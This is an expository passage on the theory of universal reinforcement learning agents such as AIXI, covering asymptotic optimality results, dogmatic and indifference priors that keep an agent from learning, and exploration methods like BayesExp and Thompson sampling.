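But the estimate can't fall that low. μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight w(μ). Staying forever is therefore worth at least w(μ)/2 under the mixture, and the estimate can't be lower than this because a Bayes-optimal agent never follows a policy it considers worse than another. If w(μ) is 2^−20, the estimate is always at least about one in two million, but infinitely many explorations would eventually push it below that. The agent must therefore stop exploring in μ after some cycle t_0.

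Now let ν be an environment that behaves like μ until t_0, after which exploring gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. We choose t_0 late enough that the last empty stretch is over. The agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it takes the same actions and receives a reward of ½ forever. The optimal value is 1, so the agent's value is exactly ½ below optimal in every cycle from t_0 on. The environment ν is computable because a program for it requires only a program for μ, the number t_0 and the new rule. ν is among the agent's candidates from the beginning, but the agent never takes an action that would distinguish ν from μ.

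Orseau calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile. The proof assumes nothing about the prior except that w(μ) is positive. A different prior may change t_0, and therefore the environment in which the agent fails, but such an environment exists for every prior that meets this condition.

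Sources disagree about what Hutter had conjectured. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that his book said AIXI would come to act optimally on average over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the stronger conjecture that AIXI's value would converge to the optimal value. Orseau's theorem refutes both, because a gap in value that stays at ½ does not vanish on average either.

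Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way. In one sense they do, because they explore exactly as much as their priors justify.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Orseau's theorem leaves open whether an agent that is not Bayes-optimal could learn every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter take up this question for deterministic environments, in which the history determines the next percept. A policy, in their definition, is also deterministic. It assigns a single action to every history, so a policy π and an environment μ together produce exactly one infinite history. Let h_t be the part of it before cycle t, and let V*_μ be the optimal value in μ. For a finite or countable class M of environments, π is strongly asymptotically optimal if

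V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, for every μ in M

and weakly asymptotically optimal if

(1/n) · Σ_{t=1}^{n} [ V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) ] → 0 as n → ∞, for every μ in M

A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of cycles in which it makes them tends to zero. For example, an agent whose gap is ½ in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero otherwise, is weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. It makes 20 such mistakes in its first million cycles, and its average gap over those cycles is about 0.00001.

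Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak definition looks somewhat arbitrary. They could, for example, have required that the number of serious mistakes grow more slowly than the logarithm of n, but they chose the weakest requirement of this form that they thought still made sense. Both definitions judge the agent only by what it can still achieve, so an agent that has trapped itself in hell counts as optimal.

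The class M in their theorems contains all deterministic computable environments. An agent for the larger class that includes random environments would also have to succeed in the deterministic ones, so the negative results apply to that class too.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter show that no policy can be strongly optimal if the discounting is computable. They begin with an environment μ where exploration is useless because up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives 0. The best policy is to play up forever, which has a value of ½. Suppose π is strongly optimal, so that its value in μ approaches ½.

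The block for cycle t is the shortest run of cycles, starting with t, that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight Γ_t. With γ = 0.95, every block is six cycles long, because six cycles carry 26.5% of the remaining weight and five carry only 22.6%.

If π plays down throughout the block that starts in cycle t, it earns nothing for more than a quarter of the weight and at most ½ for the rest. Its value in cycle t is therefore below ¾ × ½ = ⅜, which leaves a gap of more than ⅛. Since the gap goes to zero, this can happen only finitely many times, so from some cycle T on, π never plays down throughout a whole block.

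The second environment, ν, is the same as μ before cycle T. From T onwards its rules are:

- Up still pays ½.
- Down pays 0 until the agent has played down throughout a block that starts in cycle T or later.
- In the last cycle of that block, and in every later cycle, down pays 1.

In ν, the policy π never completes such a block, so it receives the same percepts as in μ and takes the same actions. Its value never exceeds ½. An agent that starts playing down in some cycle t ≥ T and never stops gets no reward until the last cycle of its block. The cycles before that last one carry at most a quarter of the weight, since otherwise a shorter run would have been the block. The agent then earns 1 for at least three quarters of the weight, so

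V*_ν(h_t) − V^π_ν(h_t) ≥ ¾ − ½ = ¼ for every t ≥ T

With γ = 0.95, the agent that holds down gives up five rewards and then earns 1 forever. Its value is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, and the gap is about 0.27.

ν belongs to the class because a program can compute it from the number T and the lengths of the blocks. The lengths are computable if the discounting is, which is why the theorem requires this. No program needs to find T by analysing π. Whatever π is, T is some definite number, and one of the programs in the class contains it. The theorem therefore applies to incomputable policies as well. Lattimore and Hutter think that strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but that such functions would be too artificial to matter.

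An agent fails in μ if it keeps testing whole blocks of down actions, and in ν if it stops. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that strong optimality essentially requires an agent to stop exploring at some point, after which the environment can change without the agent noticing.

Leike stresses that the theorem holds only for deterministic policies. A deterministic policy that is about to play six downs in a row is certain to do so, so its value is already low before the first one. An agent could instead play down at random in each cycle, independently of its other choices, with a probability that slowly shrinks towards zero. Its value in μ approaches ½, because value is an expectation and the next few cycles will probably contain no down. But six downs in a row still occur infinitely often by chance if the probability shrinks slowly enough. So a random policy's value can approach ½ without the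 agent ever permanently ceasing to complete blocks.

### No computable policy is weakly optimal

Weak optimality allows the agent to test forever, so the argument about blocks does not rule it out. But no computable policy can achieve it. Given a computable policy π, let μ be the environment that gives reward 0 for the action π would choose after the history so far and reward 1 for any other action. μ is also computable, because a program for μ can run the program for π to find that action. In μ, π has value 0 and an agent that always chooses a different action has value 1, so the average gap stays at 1 forever.

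The same argument fails for an incomputable policy, because the environment that punishes it would generally be incomputable too. AIXI is incomputable, so Orseau had to prove its failure separately.

This seems to be a problem for building a generally intelligent agent, since nobody can build an incomputable one. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy and is designed to make that policy fail. The real world doesn't generally seem to be set up this way. They see more of a problem if the environment is itself a learning agent, because the two could then become more and more complex in an endless arms race. They also note that in practice people care more about how an agent performs in the near future than in the limit.

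Random numbers might also help an agent avoid this problem. If there are only two actions and the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, it will avoid the punished action half of the time, provided the environment fixes that action beforehand. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent with a random number generator could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely.

### Horizons that grow with age

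For some discount functions, no policy, even an incomputable one, can be weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), which give the agent a horizon proportional to its age. They again compare two environments, but now the agent would need to explore for as many steps as it has already taken.

In μ, up gives a reward of ½ and down gives ¼. Suppose a policy plays down from cycle 1,000 to cycle 2,000. In cycle 1,000, this run has about half of the remaining weight, so the policy's value is about ⅜ instead of ½. In cycle 1,500, the rest of the run still has a quarter of the remaining weight, so the value is 1/16 below ½. The gap is therefore at least 1/16 from cycle 1,000 to cycle 1,500, which is a quarter of the first 2,000 cycles, so the average gap over those 2,000 cycles is at least 1/64.

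The proportions are the same for a run from any cycle t to cycle 2t. If a policy played infinitely many runs of this kind, its average gap would keep returning to at least 1/64, so it could not go to zero. A weakly optimal policy must therefore stop playing them after some cycle T.

In ν, down gives a reward of ¼ at first, but from cycle T onwards an agent can raise this to 1 by playing down in every cycle from some t to 2t. The higher reward starts in cycle 2t. The policy π never completes such a run, so its value is at most ½. An agent that starts in cycle t and keeps playing down receives ¼ for the first half of the remaining weight and 1 for the second half, so its value is ⅛ + ½ = ⅝. The policy π therefore has a gap of at least ⅛ in every cycle from T on, and its average gap doesn't go to zero.

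Lattimore and Hutter expected a similar proof to work whenever the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, though they warned that it would be messy. Leike cites such a theorem from Lattimore's 2013 work, under which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the effective horizon H_t(ε) becomes negligible compared with t for every ε.

### An agent that explores in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. It works from a fixed list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, … of all these environments. In each cycle, its model is the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history. Most of the time, it acts optimally for that model.

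The rest of the time, it explores. In each cycle i, a burst begins with probability 1/i and lasts for about log i cycles. During a burst, the agent ignores its model and chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. Lattimore and Hutter describe the case of two actions and say that any finite number would work. With natural logarithms, the agent spends just under 30 of its first thousand cycles exploring, but only about 100 of its first million.

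The agent changes its model only finitely many times. It discards a model as soon as that model makes a wrong prediction and moves down the list, but it never goes past the true environment, which always agrees with the history. The model it finally keeps may still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried.

Suppose the average gap of the optimal policy for this final model did not vanish in the true environment. The gap would then be sizeable in so many cycles i that the burst probabilities 1/i over those cycles would add up to infinity. With probability one, infinitely many bursts would therefore start in cycles where this policy performs badly. If the burst probabilities are cut to 1/i², their sum over all cycles is finite and the agent eventually stops exploring.

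In such a cycle, the truly optimal policy does much better than the model's policy, so following it must produce a percept that contradicts the model within some number h of cycles. For geometric discounting, h depends on the size of the gap but not on the agent's age. The bursts keep getting longer, so eventually they all last at least h cycles. In each burst, the coin tosses have the same small chance, about 2^−h, of producing exactly the optimal policy's actions. Over infinitely many bursts, this happens at least once with probability one, and the agent would have to discard its final model. Since it never does, the model's policy must have been good enough.

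For any fixed h, the fraction of cycles in which the agent will explore within the next h cycles goes to zero. In the long run, the agent's value is therefore usually close to that of the model's policy, despite the exploration.

The proof does not give a useful estimate of when the agent will have learned. With γ = 0.95, detecting a gap of 0.1 may take 45 cycles of correct actions. Bursts reach that length only around cycle 3 × 10^19, and the chance that coin tosses select all 45 correct actions in any given burst is then less than one in 10^13.

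The bursts have to get longer because an environment could show a difference only after a longer run of exploratory actions, which an agent trying only single actions would miss. Leike similarly says that asymptotic optimality in general requires an agent to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

This agent tosses coins, although a policy is defined as deterministic. Lattimore and Hutter say that one can replace the tosses with fixed infinite sequences that are Martin-Löf random, meaning that they pass every computable test of randomness. The resulting policy is deterministic and works in all the environments, although the proof is delicate. No program can compute this policy, as their second negative theorem implies.

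No program can run the agent, even with a random number generator, because no program can find the first environment on the list that agrees with the history. A program can find it for smaller classes, such as the class of MDPs with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards. For these classes, a computer with a random number generator could in principle run the agent.

If the list starts with the simplest environments, the agent should behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. But it needs to choose its own actions, whereas Hutter's self-optimizing property requires a policy to do well after any past actions. Lattimore and Hutter note that a version of his theorem also holds for averages over time. If any policy had this weaker self-optimizing property for all computable environments, AIXI would have it too. Orseau proved that AIXI doesn't, so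 no policy has it for all of them.

### Opposite demands on the horizon

A growing horizon helps a Bayesian agent in ergodic MDPs because the number of cycles it needs to explore such an MDP to a given accuracy does not depend on how far ahead it plans.

No such fixed amount of exploration exists for the class of all computable environments. However long the agent's horizon is, some environment gives its reward only after a wait of about that length. If the horizon is proportional to the agent's age, each thorough test takes up a fixed fraction of its life so far, and the agent can't repeat such tests forever without lowering its average reward.

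| discount weights | cycles that carry half the remaining weight, in cycle 1,000,000 | Bayesian agent learns all ergodic MDPs in its class | weakly optimal policy for all deterministic computable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^t | 14 | depends on the prior | exists |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 1,387 | yes | exists |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1,000,000 | yes | no deterministic one exists |

The two columns on the right concern different kinds of agent. By Orseau's theorem, a Bayes-optimal agent fails in some computable environment under all three kinds of discounting. The weakly optimal policies in the last column have to explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would.

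The weights e^(−√t)/√t avoid both problems, because the horizon grows without limit but becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter proved their positive result only for geometric discounting and expected it to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. Leike reports that Lattimore later used a different agent to extend the result to every horizon that grows more slowly than age.

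Legg and Hutter had proposed dropping discounting and considering only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that an agent could maximise its total reward. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold in that setting, but their positive result does not.

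## How the choice of prior can keep AIXI from learning (2015)

Orseau proved that for every prior there is an environment in which AIXI eventually fails. In his proof, the environment changes its behaviour after the agent has stopped exploring, so AIXI might still do well in ordinary tasks, such as choosing between slot machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any computable policy, even a poor one, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it, provided the policy's rewards do not fall too close to zero. These priors give positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, as Hutter's definition requires.

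### Why the machine matters less in prediction

If one universal machine can run another's programs with a 100-bit interpreter, then the complexity of any string is at most 100 bits greater on the first machine than on the second. This follows from the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. On a computable sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 1.4 errors per bit of the shortest program, so changing the machine raises the bound by at most about 140 errors over the whole infinite sequence. The predictors for both machines converge to the truth, so their predictions also converge to each other.

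The constant can be large. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), many people regard the subjectivity of this choice as a main challenge for the theory, since two universal predictors can agree up to a constant factor and still make different predictions. Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually handle this by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes.

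A predictor can't avoid the data that would correct its prior. But if an agent's prior makes an action look disastrous, the agent avoids that action and never receives the percepts that would show the prior to be wrong.

Such a prior is easy to build. If ξ is a universal mixture, ρ is any lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, and q and q′ are positive rationals with q + q′ ≤ 1, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture. The class already contains ρ, so only the weights change. We can therefore put 99.9% of the weight on a single environment of our choice, and the mixture still dominates every environment in the class.

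### A prior under which no action matters

Leike and Hutter's first example is the indifference prior, for an agent that lives for m cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1. They start from a universal machine U and build a new machine U′, whose programs each consist of m extra bits followed by a program p for U. In each cycle, U′ reads the next extra bit. If the bit is 0, U′ passes the agent's action to p unchanged, and if it is 1, U′ passes the opposite action. U′ is still universal, because m zeros followed by p behave on U′ as p does on U.

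Suppose m = 1 and the program p rewards action 0. On U′, the program 0p rewards action 0 and the program 1p rewards action 1. They have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the agent expects the same reward from both actions. If m is larger, the agent may find out in cycle 1 that action 0 brings a reward, but cycle 2 has its own extra bit, so the agent learns nothing about which action to choose then. All policies have the same value in this mixture, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

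Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. The construction also depends on m, so the agent's actions matter again if it lives longer than the machine's designer assumed.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for agents without a fixed lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε > 0. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes an action that π would not take, ν gives it a reward of 0 in that cycle and forever after. A program can approximate ξ from below and can compute π, so ν is in AIXI's class. The new mixture is

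ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Leike and Hutter prove that if a history h is consistent with π and

V^π_ξ(h) > ε

then π's next action is the only optimal action for an agent that uses ξ′. The condition concerns the value of π in the original mixture ξ.

Both ν and ξ give the same probability to every history consistent with π, so following π provides no evidence for or against ν. The posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), and that of the ξ part stays at ε/(1 + ε). If the agent continues with π, its value is V^π_ξ(h) under both parts, which is more than ε. If it deviates, the ν part contributes nothing, and the ξ part contributes at most ε/(1 + ε) because no value exceeds 1. Since this is less than ε, the agent doesn't deviate.

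For example, let π be "always play up" in the up/down environment, where up gives a reward of ½ and down gives 1. With ε = 0.01, the ν part has a weight of about 0.99. Suppose the agent has played up for long enough that ξ predicts a reward of ½ from up with near certainty. Up then has a value of about 0.5, while down has a value of at most 0.0099, even if ξ correctly predicts a reward of 1 from down. The discounting makes no difference, because under the dogmatic prior the agent expects the loss from playing down to last forever. With an ordinary prior over two candidates, an agent with a long enough horizon tried down because the chance of a lasting gain outweighed a brief loss.

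We can also choose ε so that the agent plays up for its entire life. If the true environment, which is deterministic, has weight 2^−20 in ξ, its posterior weight never falls below that. The value of always playing up under ξ is therefore always at least 2^−21, and ε = 2^−22 satisfies the condition in every cycle. By Leike and Hutter's estimate, the machine behind this dogmatic prior needs at most 22 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. This prior halves the agent's reward in every cycle, although in passive prediction 22 extra bits would raise the error bound by only about 31 wrong guesses.

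A single deviation would be enough to end the dogma. If something forced the agent to play down once and it received a reward of 1, that would refute ν and leave only ξ. The agent could also choose to leave π if π's rewards became so poor that V^π_ξ(h) fell below ε, since it would then have little expected reward to lose.

Leike and Hutter conclude that for every computable policy π, some universal prior gives AIXI almost the same value as π in every environment, computable or not. To show this, they choose a number of cycles after which the remaining discount weight is negligible. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive value under ξ after each of them, so a small enough ε is below all of these values. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 1%, 90 cycles are enough. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every deterministic policy is uniquely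 optimal under some universal prior, as long as the agent has followed it so far.

In his thesis, Leike adapts the proof to classes that don't contain their own mixture. He gives each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell when it deviates, and he moves most of the environment's weight to the twin. Any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, can therefore have such a prior if its class contains the twins.

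Leike's thesis adds a third bad prior, called the Gödel prior. It targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl considers programs of limited length and running time that choose actions and estimate the value they will achieve. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its value, then follows the proven program with the highest estimate. Leike alters the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers. If it found one, it would make every program output an impossible value estimate. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the machine behaves as before. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and has none to follow.

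### Success in ordinary tasks

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at tasks that simple algorithms solve. In a bandit problem where one arm gives a reward with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, the agent may play the worse arm forever. In an MDP, it can get stuck in any loop that gives some reward. The same holds for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent's observations don't fully reveal the current state.

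Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and the others incorrectly. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI averages a reward of ⅓ per bit, while random guessing would average ½.

This last failure occurs only if the agent looks more than one cycle ahead. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds in sequence prediction if its horizon is always one cycle. Hutter's bound on its errors is then finite for every universal machine, though its size depends on the machine. With that horizon, the dogmatic agent eventually learns that π's next guess will be wrong. The one-cycle value of following π is then close to zero, so the condition V^π_ξ(h) > ε fails and the agent guesses the other bit. The reward it receives refutes ν. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the rewards that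 π will earn later, so the value of π stays near ⅓.

This is consistent with Hutter's theorem about ergodic MDPs and growing horizons, because that theorem covers only environments without hells, whereas AIXI's class includes environments that have them.

If the horizon is bounded, removing the hells from the class isn't enough. A finite ergodic MDP may send the agent through 1,000 states without reward before it can return. With γ = 0.95, rewards after those 1,000 cycles can add only about 5 × 10^−23 of the maximum value, so the detour is practically as bad as a hell.

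Without an assumption about the universal machine, we cannot claim that AIXI succeeds in all bandit problems, all ergodic MDPs or all partially observable MDPs. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no general invariance theorem. On-policy value convergence still holds, so the dogmatic agent learns the value of the policy it is stuck following.

### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

AIXI is Pareto-optimal for any universal prior, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy, however bad, is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

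No policy σ improves on a policy π in this sense. If one did, there would be a history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history and then responds to the agent's next action. If the action is the one π takes, the agent goes to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it goes to hell. In this environment π does better than σ, so σ does not improve on π everywhere. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments π's "buddies". They are partially observable MDPs with finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even when only that much smaller class of environments is considered.

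The other criterion that AIXI meets is maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the discounted form that Leike and Hutter use, a policy's score is its value in each environment at the start of its life, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V^π_ν = V^π_ξ

The score is the value of π in the mixture. AIXI maximises that value by definition, so it has the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent.

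With a different prior, AIXI's score can be close to the lowest possible, which is the score of an agent that tries to minimise its reward. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that score, for instance by storing that agent's actions for the first few cycles in a table. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate this policy.

AIXI can also score badly if the agent stays the same and only the test's weights change. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button, and the test puts 99% of its weight on an environment where pressing left first leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. The remaining 1% is spread over all environments as before. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. Similarly, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under some universal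 prior.

Comparing two agents by their Legg–Hutter scores therefore has no definite meaning until the machine is fixed. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for artificial general intelligence defined by performance over a distribution of tasks. It proves that no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution, and that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can stop an agent from counting as generally intelligent.

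### Bayes-optimality and the search for a natural machine

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. This holds even when a dogmatic prior makes AIXI always play "up". For an agent with a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Bayes-optimality therefore rules out a policy only after we have chosen the prior, so the guarantee is only as strong as our reasons for that choice.

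The better reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they don't claim that any machine in common use has this defect. But we can't exclude the bad machines without a criterion that distinguishes them from the good ones.

Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to measure how natural each universal machine is. Every universal machine can simulate every other, and some simulations need shorter programs than others. Müller gave shorter programs higher probability and imagined moving at random from machine to machine with these probabilities. A stable distribution for this process would have provided the measure, but he found that none exists.

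Another option is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with short programs. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because all programs on that machine have more than m bits. It is much less effective against dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the reference machine. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the reference machine takes little more than a description of π and ε on top of the reference machine's description of itself, and that is short for a policy like "always play up". A limit on program length restricts how complicated the dogma can be and how poor π's rewards can get before the agent abandons π, but it allows simple dogmas, and someone still has to choose the reference machine.

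More recent proposals don't supply a criterion either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because they expect others to do so. People could still write programs in their preferred languages through interpreters. This keeps the constants in prediction theorems small, but the 7-bit example shows that a small constant does not protect an agent from a dogmatic prior.

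Averaging over all universal machines, instead of choosing one, still requires a choice of weights over the machines. Young studies a predictor that averages this way and updates the weights on a set of earlier sequences. He proves that the mixtures obtainable this way are exactly the ordinary universal mixtures. Some weights therefore produce a dogmatic prior when the same construction is applied to environments with actions. Earlier data could help an agent only if they showed what happens when somebody departs from π, so records of agents that always played "up" would not correct the dogmatic prior.

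### Two recent statements of the guarantee

Two recent papers, both co-authored by Hutter, describe AIXI's guarantee quite differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions dogmatic priors in an appendix and notes that one can choose the universal machine so that Solomonoff's prior becomes dogmatic. It says AIXI may fail to converge to optimal behaviour because "it is possible to choose a bad universal prior". This understates the problem, because Orseau's theorem, which the appendix cites, applies to good priors as well. The appendix also lists Pareto optimality and self-optimization among AIXI's "nice optimality results", although in AIXI's own class every policy is Pareto optimal and self-optimization is unattainable.

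Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, state AIXI's optimality more exactly. They call AIXI optimal for the class of all computable environments, meaning that it maximises expected reward averaged over these environments with the universal prior as weights, though it does not achieve the highest reward in every one. Their overview doesn't discuss dogmatic priors. They write that the choice of universal machine is "often considered irrelevant" in the limit, because an interpreter of fixed size can translate between machines, but they allow that it may matter in practice. For AIXI the choice can matter in the limit too, as the agent that plays up forever shows.

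Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. A dogmatic agent has that certainty before its first action. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it, as a possible remedy for the dependence on the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead recommends giving AIXI an additional reason to explore that its prior cannot remove.

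## Agents that add exploration to the Bayesian mixture (2013–2026)

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. A dogmatic prior can make the agent expect no such gain from the start, and by Orseau's theorem, for every prior there is some environment in which the agent stops exploring too early. Since 2013, several researchers have designed agents that still base their beliefs on the mixture ξ but have an additional reason to explore.

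### Measuring what an action can teach

One such reason is information. The expected information gain of an action is the amount by which its result should change the posterior weights:

Σ_ν w(ν | h) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here KL(ν ‖ ξ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected logarithm, if ν is true, of the ratio of ν's probability for the coming percepts to ξ's. If all candidates make the same predictions for an action, ξ makes them too, and the gain is zero. In the button machine with weights of ½, pressing left has an expected gain of about 0.12 bits, while pressing right has none because both candidates give it the same reward probability.

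Orseau designed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, they differ from AIXI only in their utility function. One version maximises the entropy of its percepts, a measure of their unpredictability. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, warn that noise distracts this version. Once it knows that the left of two buttons gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.7, it prefers the right button because that outcome is slightly less predictable (0.88 bits against 0.72), even though it can learn nothing more from either.

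The version that maximises information gain has no such preference for noise. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI's on-policy guarantee does not cover, but its objective does not include reward.

### BayesExp

Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, combines this information-seeking agent with AIXI. It uses a threshold ε_t that falls towards zero over time. Whenever it is not already exploring, it calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve within the effective horizon H_t(ε_t). If this exceeds ε_t, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and calculates again.

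The up/down agent with γ = 0.85 never tried down, because its prior gave only a 0.1 chance that down was the better action. Trying down would settle the question, for an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. Playing up doesn't change this figure, so BayesExp tries down when its threshold falls below it. A dogmatic prior makes the expected gain smaller, which only delays the trial. In the earlier example with ε = 0.01, the agent was about 99% sure that down led to hell, and the expected gain is still about 0.08 bits. With the more dogmatic prior of ε = 2^−22, the threshold has to fall to about 0.000006 bits.

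BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Leike and Hutter divide Lattimore's proof into three parts.

The first part shows that the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal whenever the agent is not exploring. Suppose that the true environment μ has posterior weight 0.1 and that no policy has an expected information gain above 0.001 bits. This gain is a sum that includes the term 0.1 · KL(μ ‖ ξ), so KL(μ ‖ ξ) is at most 0.01 bits under every policy. By Pinsker's inequality, μ and ξ then differ by less than 0.06 in the probability of any event within the horizon. Each policy's value in μ is therefore within about 0.06 of its value in ξ, so the best policy for ξ is at most about 0.12 worse in μ than the best policy for μ. Because the posterior weight of μ does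 not go to zero, this shortfall vanishes as the threshold falls from 0.001 bits toward zero.

The second part shows that exploration takes up a vanishing fraction of the agent's time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains why: if the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The prior weights 1/(i(i+1)), for example, have an entropy of about 3 bits. By the agent's own expectation, all its explorations together can't gain more than that. If the threshold in cycle 1,000,000 is 0.07 bits, every earlier exploration promised more than 0.07 bits, so the expected number of explorations is at most 43. With γ = 0.95 each lasts at most 52 cycles, which makes about 2,200 cycles of exploration in the first million. (This is an expectation under ξ. In the true environment, dominance allows it to be larger by a factor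 of at most 1/w(μ).)

AIXI's usual weights, 2^−K(ν), have infinite entropy, so this argument needs a prior whose weights fall faster. The nth environment in a computable list has a weight of at least order 1/(n (log n)²). Weights of that size each contribute about 1/(n log n) to the entropy, and the sum of these contributions diverges.

The third part combines the first two. The agent is nearly optimal when it doesn't explore, and the fraction of cycles in which it explores goes to zero, so its average gap also goes to zero.

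The same calculation shows what the horizon has to do with it. The number of explorations is at most of the order of 1/ε_t, and each lasts at most H_t(ε_t) cycles, so their share of the first t cycles vanishes if

H_t(ε_t) / (t · ε_t) → 0

Leike and Hutter use this condition for a variant of BayesExp that is easier to compute. BayesExp requires exactly optimal policies, and they did not expect any program to find these even in the limit. Their variant accepts a reward-seeking policy within 2^−t of the best and an information-seeking policy within ε_t/2 of the best. It is still weakly optimal, and it is limit computable, meaning that a program that keeps revising its answer eventually settles on the agent's next action.

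### Thompson sampling

An agent can also explore without calculating information gain, by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random. William Thompson proposed this for bandit problems in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use the following version, in which ε_t again falls to zero:

1. Draw an environment ρ at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight.
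2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) cycles.
3. Update the posterior and start again.

In the up/down example, each draw has a one-in-ten chance of selecting the candidate in which down is rewarded. When that happens, the agent chooses down and learns the truth. This takes ten draws on average, regardless of the discounting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends extra exploration for AIXI and gives Thompson sampling as an example.

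The guarantee is asymptotic optimality in mean. It requires the expected gap to vanish in every environment μ of the class:

E[ V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) ] → 0 as t → ∞

The expectation is over the histories that the agent and μ generate. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to requiring that the probability of a gap larger than any fixed size goes to zero. Strong optimality implies optimality in mean, but an agent that is optimal in mean may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the probability of making one at time t goes to zero as t grows.

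Weak optimality also allows endless mistakes, but neither criterion implies the other. An agent that is certain to have a gap of ½ in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no gap in other cycles, is weakly optimal, but its expected gap keeps returning to ½. The opposite case is an agent whose lifetime is divided into blocks, with block n running from cycle 2^n up to cycle 2^(n+1). Independently in each block, the agent has a gap of ½ throughout with probability 1/n, and no gap otherwise. The expected gap in block n is 1/(2n), which goes to zero. But the fractions 1/n add up to infinity, so with probability one the agent has infinitely many bad blocks. Each block is as long as all the time before it, so the average gap is at least ¼ at the end of each bad block.

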